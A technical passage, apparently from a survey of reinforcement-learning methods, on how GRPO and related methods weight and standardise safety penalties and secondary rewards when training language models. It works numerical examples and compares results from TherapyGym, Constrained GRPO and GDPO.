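*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) also used GRPO, but its results depended heavily on the penalty weight, λ. It trained a chatbot to practise cognitive behavioural therapy with simulated patients. Another language model graded each conversation on nine skills, from 0 to 1, and flagged up to four safety failures, such as not responding to a crisis. Each flag subtracted λ from the reward.

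The experiments used penalty weights (λ) of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. Training without a penalty raised the average violation rate from 0.38 to 0.43. Training with λ = 0.1 lowered it to 0.13 and also produced a higher average skill score than training without the penalty (0.59 versus 0.53). Weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable.

Huang and colleagues explain that the larger weights often made the total reward negative early in training and restricted exploration too much. A negative total can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO subtracts the group average, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the training update.

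The formula, which adds up the nine skill scores, also may not match what the software computed. The untrained model's scores total about 1.4 and it had about 1.5 flags per conversation, so its reward would still average about 1.1 at λ = 0.2. If the software averaged the skill scores instead, the reward would be about 0.01 at λ = 0.1 and −0.14 at λ = 0.2, which fits the researchers' account much better.

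The weight probably mattered because the penalty was about as large as the differences in skill. Each group in TherapyGym had four conversations. Suppose their average skill scores are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and only the most skilful one has a safety flag. GRPO gives them these scores:

| λ | Skill 0.10 | Skill 0.15 | Skill 0.20 | Skill 0.25, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
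| 0.1 | −1.41 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.70 | −1.72 |

Between 0 and 0.2, the weight determines whether training encourages the flagged conversation. By 1.0, the penalty is close to its limit of −1.73 and obscures most of the information about skill, so even the worst therapist of the four gets a clearly positive score. In SafeTask, the penalty for a catastrophe was already large compared with the other differences in reward, so multiplying it by 8 could have much less effect.

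Errors by the grader could add to the instability. When Huang and colleagues compared the grader with human experts, only 61 of its 129 safety flags were correct. At a high weight, one false flag can give the best conversation in a group the lowest score.

TherapyGym's failures were also easier to remove through training. They were common, so most groups probably contained some, and responding properly to a crisis didn't require extra calls that the reward penalised.

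### Standardising each reward separately

A designer can keep normalisation from cancelling an increase in the penalty weight λ by standardising the task reward and the cost separately and applying λ afterwards. The cost then lowers the score of a lone violator in a group of eight by 2.65λ. If harm adds to the cost but doesn't change the task reward, the average score of the lone checker in the earlier example, at a hazard rate of 10%, becomes positive once λ exceeds about 11. Under ordinary GRPO, no penalty was large enough to make that score positive.

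Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, recommend this for Lagrange multipliers. They show that standardising the sum turns each weight λ into an effective weight of

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of that cost within the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the whole sum. Raising one weight increases $\sigma_S$ and so reduces the effective weight of everything else.

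For example, suppose half the answers earn the task reward, two unrelated costs each affect one answer in eight, and all three terms have a weight of 1. Each cost then has an effective weight of 0.48. Raising the first cost's weight to 8 only about doubles its effective weight, to 0.98, and reduces the second cost's effective weight to 0.12, even though the second cost's own weight is still 1.

Girgis and colleagues tested both versions in a gridworld with lava and a battery, where the agent was allowed to break each rule up to 1% of the time. When the sum was standardised, violations fell almost to zero and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When the terms were standardised separately, the agent used its allowance. In a driving benchmark, separate standardising raised the share of ordinary scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%, and the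 overall score from 0.743 to 0.774, but the car made less progress along its route.

Dong and colleagues cite this method as their Lagrangian GRPO. If they standardised the parts separately too, cancellation doesn't explain why it failed in their tests. The multiplier may not have had time to grow in 20 to 40 training steps.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward separately to preserve differences that GRPO loses by standardising the total. Suppose a model gives two answers, each of which can earn two rewards of 1. Under GRPO, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same pair of scores as totals of 0 and 2, so earning both rewards counts for no more than earning one. Standardising the rewards separately doubles the scores in the second case. *GDPO* then rescales all the scores in a training batch together so that they don't grow as the designer adds rewards.

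A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call tools correctly and in the right format reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. When training subtracted the group average but didn't divide by the standard deviation, the format was never correct. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format may have had too little influence. Leaving out the division can therefore create a new problem when rewards have different scales.

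Standardising each reward separately doesn't guarantee that the weights work as intended. Liu and colleagues also rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for staying under 4,000 tokens. The models learned the easier length rule first, and accuracy dropped early in training. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long, with either method.

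What worked better was to give the length reward only for correct answers. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model had the following results:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
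| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Girgis and colleagues took the opposite approach on school mathematics problems, making short answers the main objective and correctness a constraint. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method got 88.7% right in 257 tokens on average, while GDPO got 76.8% right in 127. A Lagrangian method with a critic, which doesn't use group standardisation, got 89.1% right in 328 tokens.

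*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs and lessons, is less favourable to standardising rewards separately. None of its four GDPO-style runs beat a simpler method that gave secondary rewards only for correct answers. In the first run, five separately standardised rewards diluted the signal for correctness. One run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so this isn't a clean test. But the collection's advice to make secondary rewards depend on correctness agrees with Liu and colleagues' results.

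That advice needs care when the secondary reward is for safety. If an agent loses points for harm only when it completes the task, a harmful failure scores the same as a harmless one. A safety penalty should apply whether or not the task succeeds.

In long conversations, it is also hard to trace a penalty to the turn that caused it. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, points out that GDPO gives rare but consistent safety violations a large influence. But GDPO adds up the rewards from all turns before standardising them, so it doesn't separate the turn that caused a penalty from the others. The paper's own method, T²-GRPO, is designed to assign credit to individual turns.
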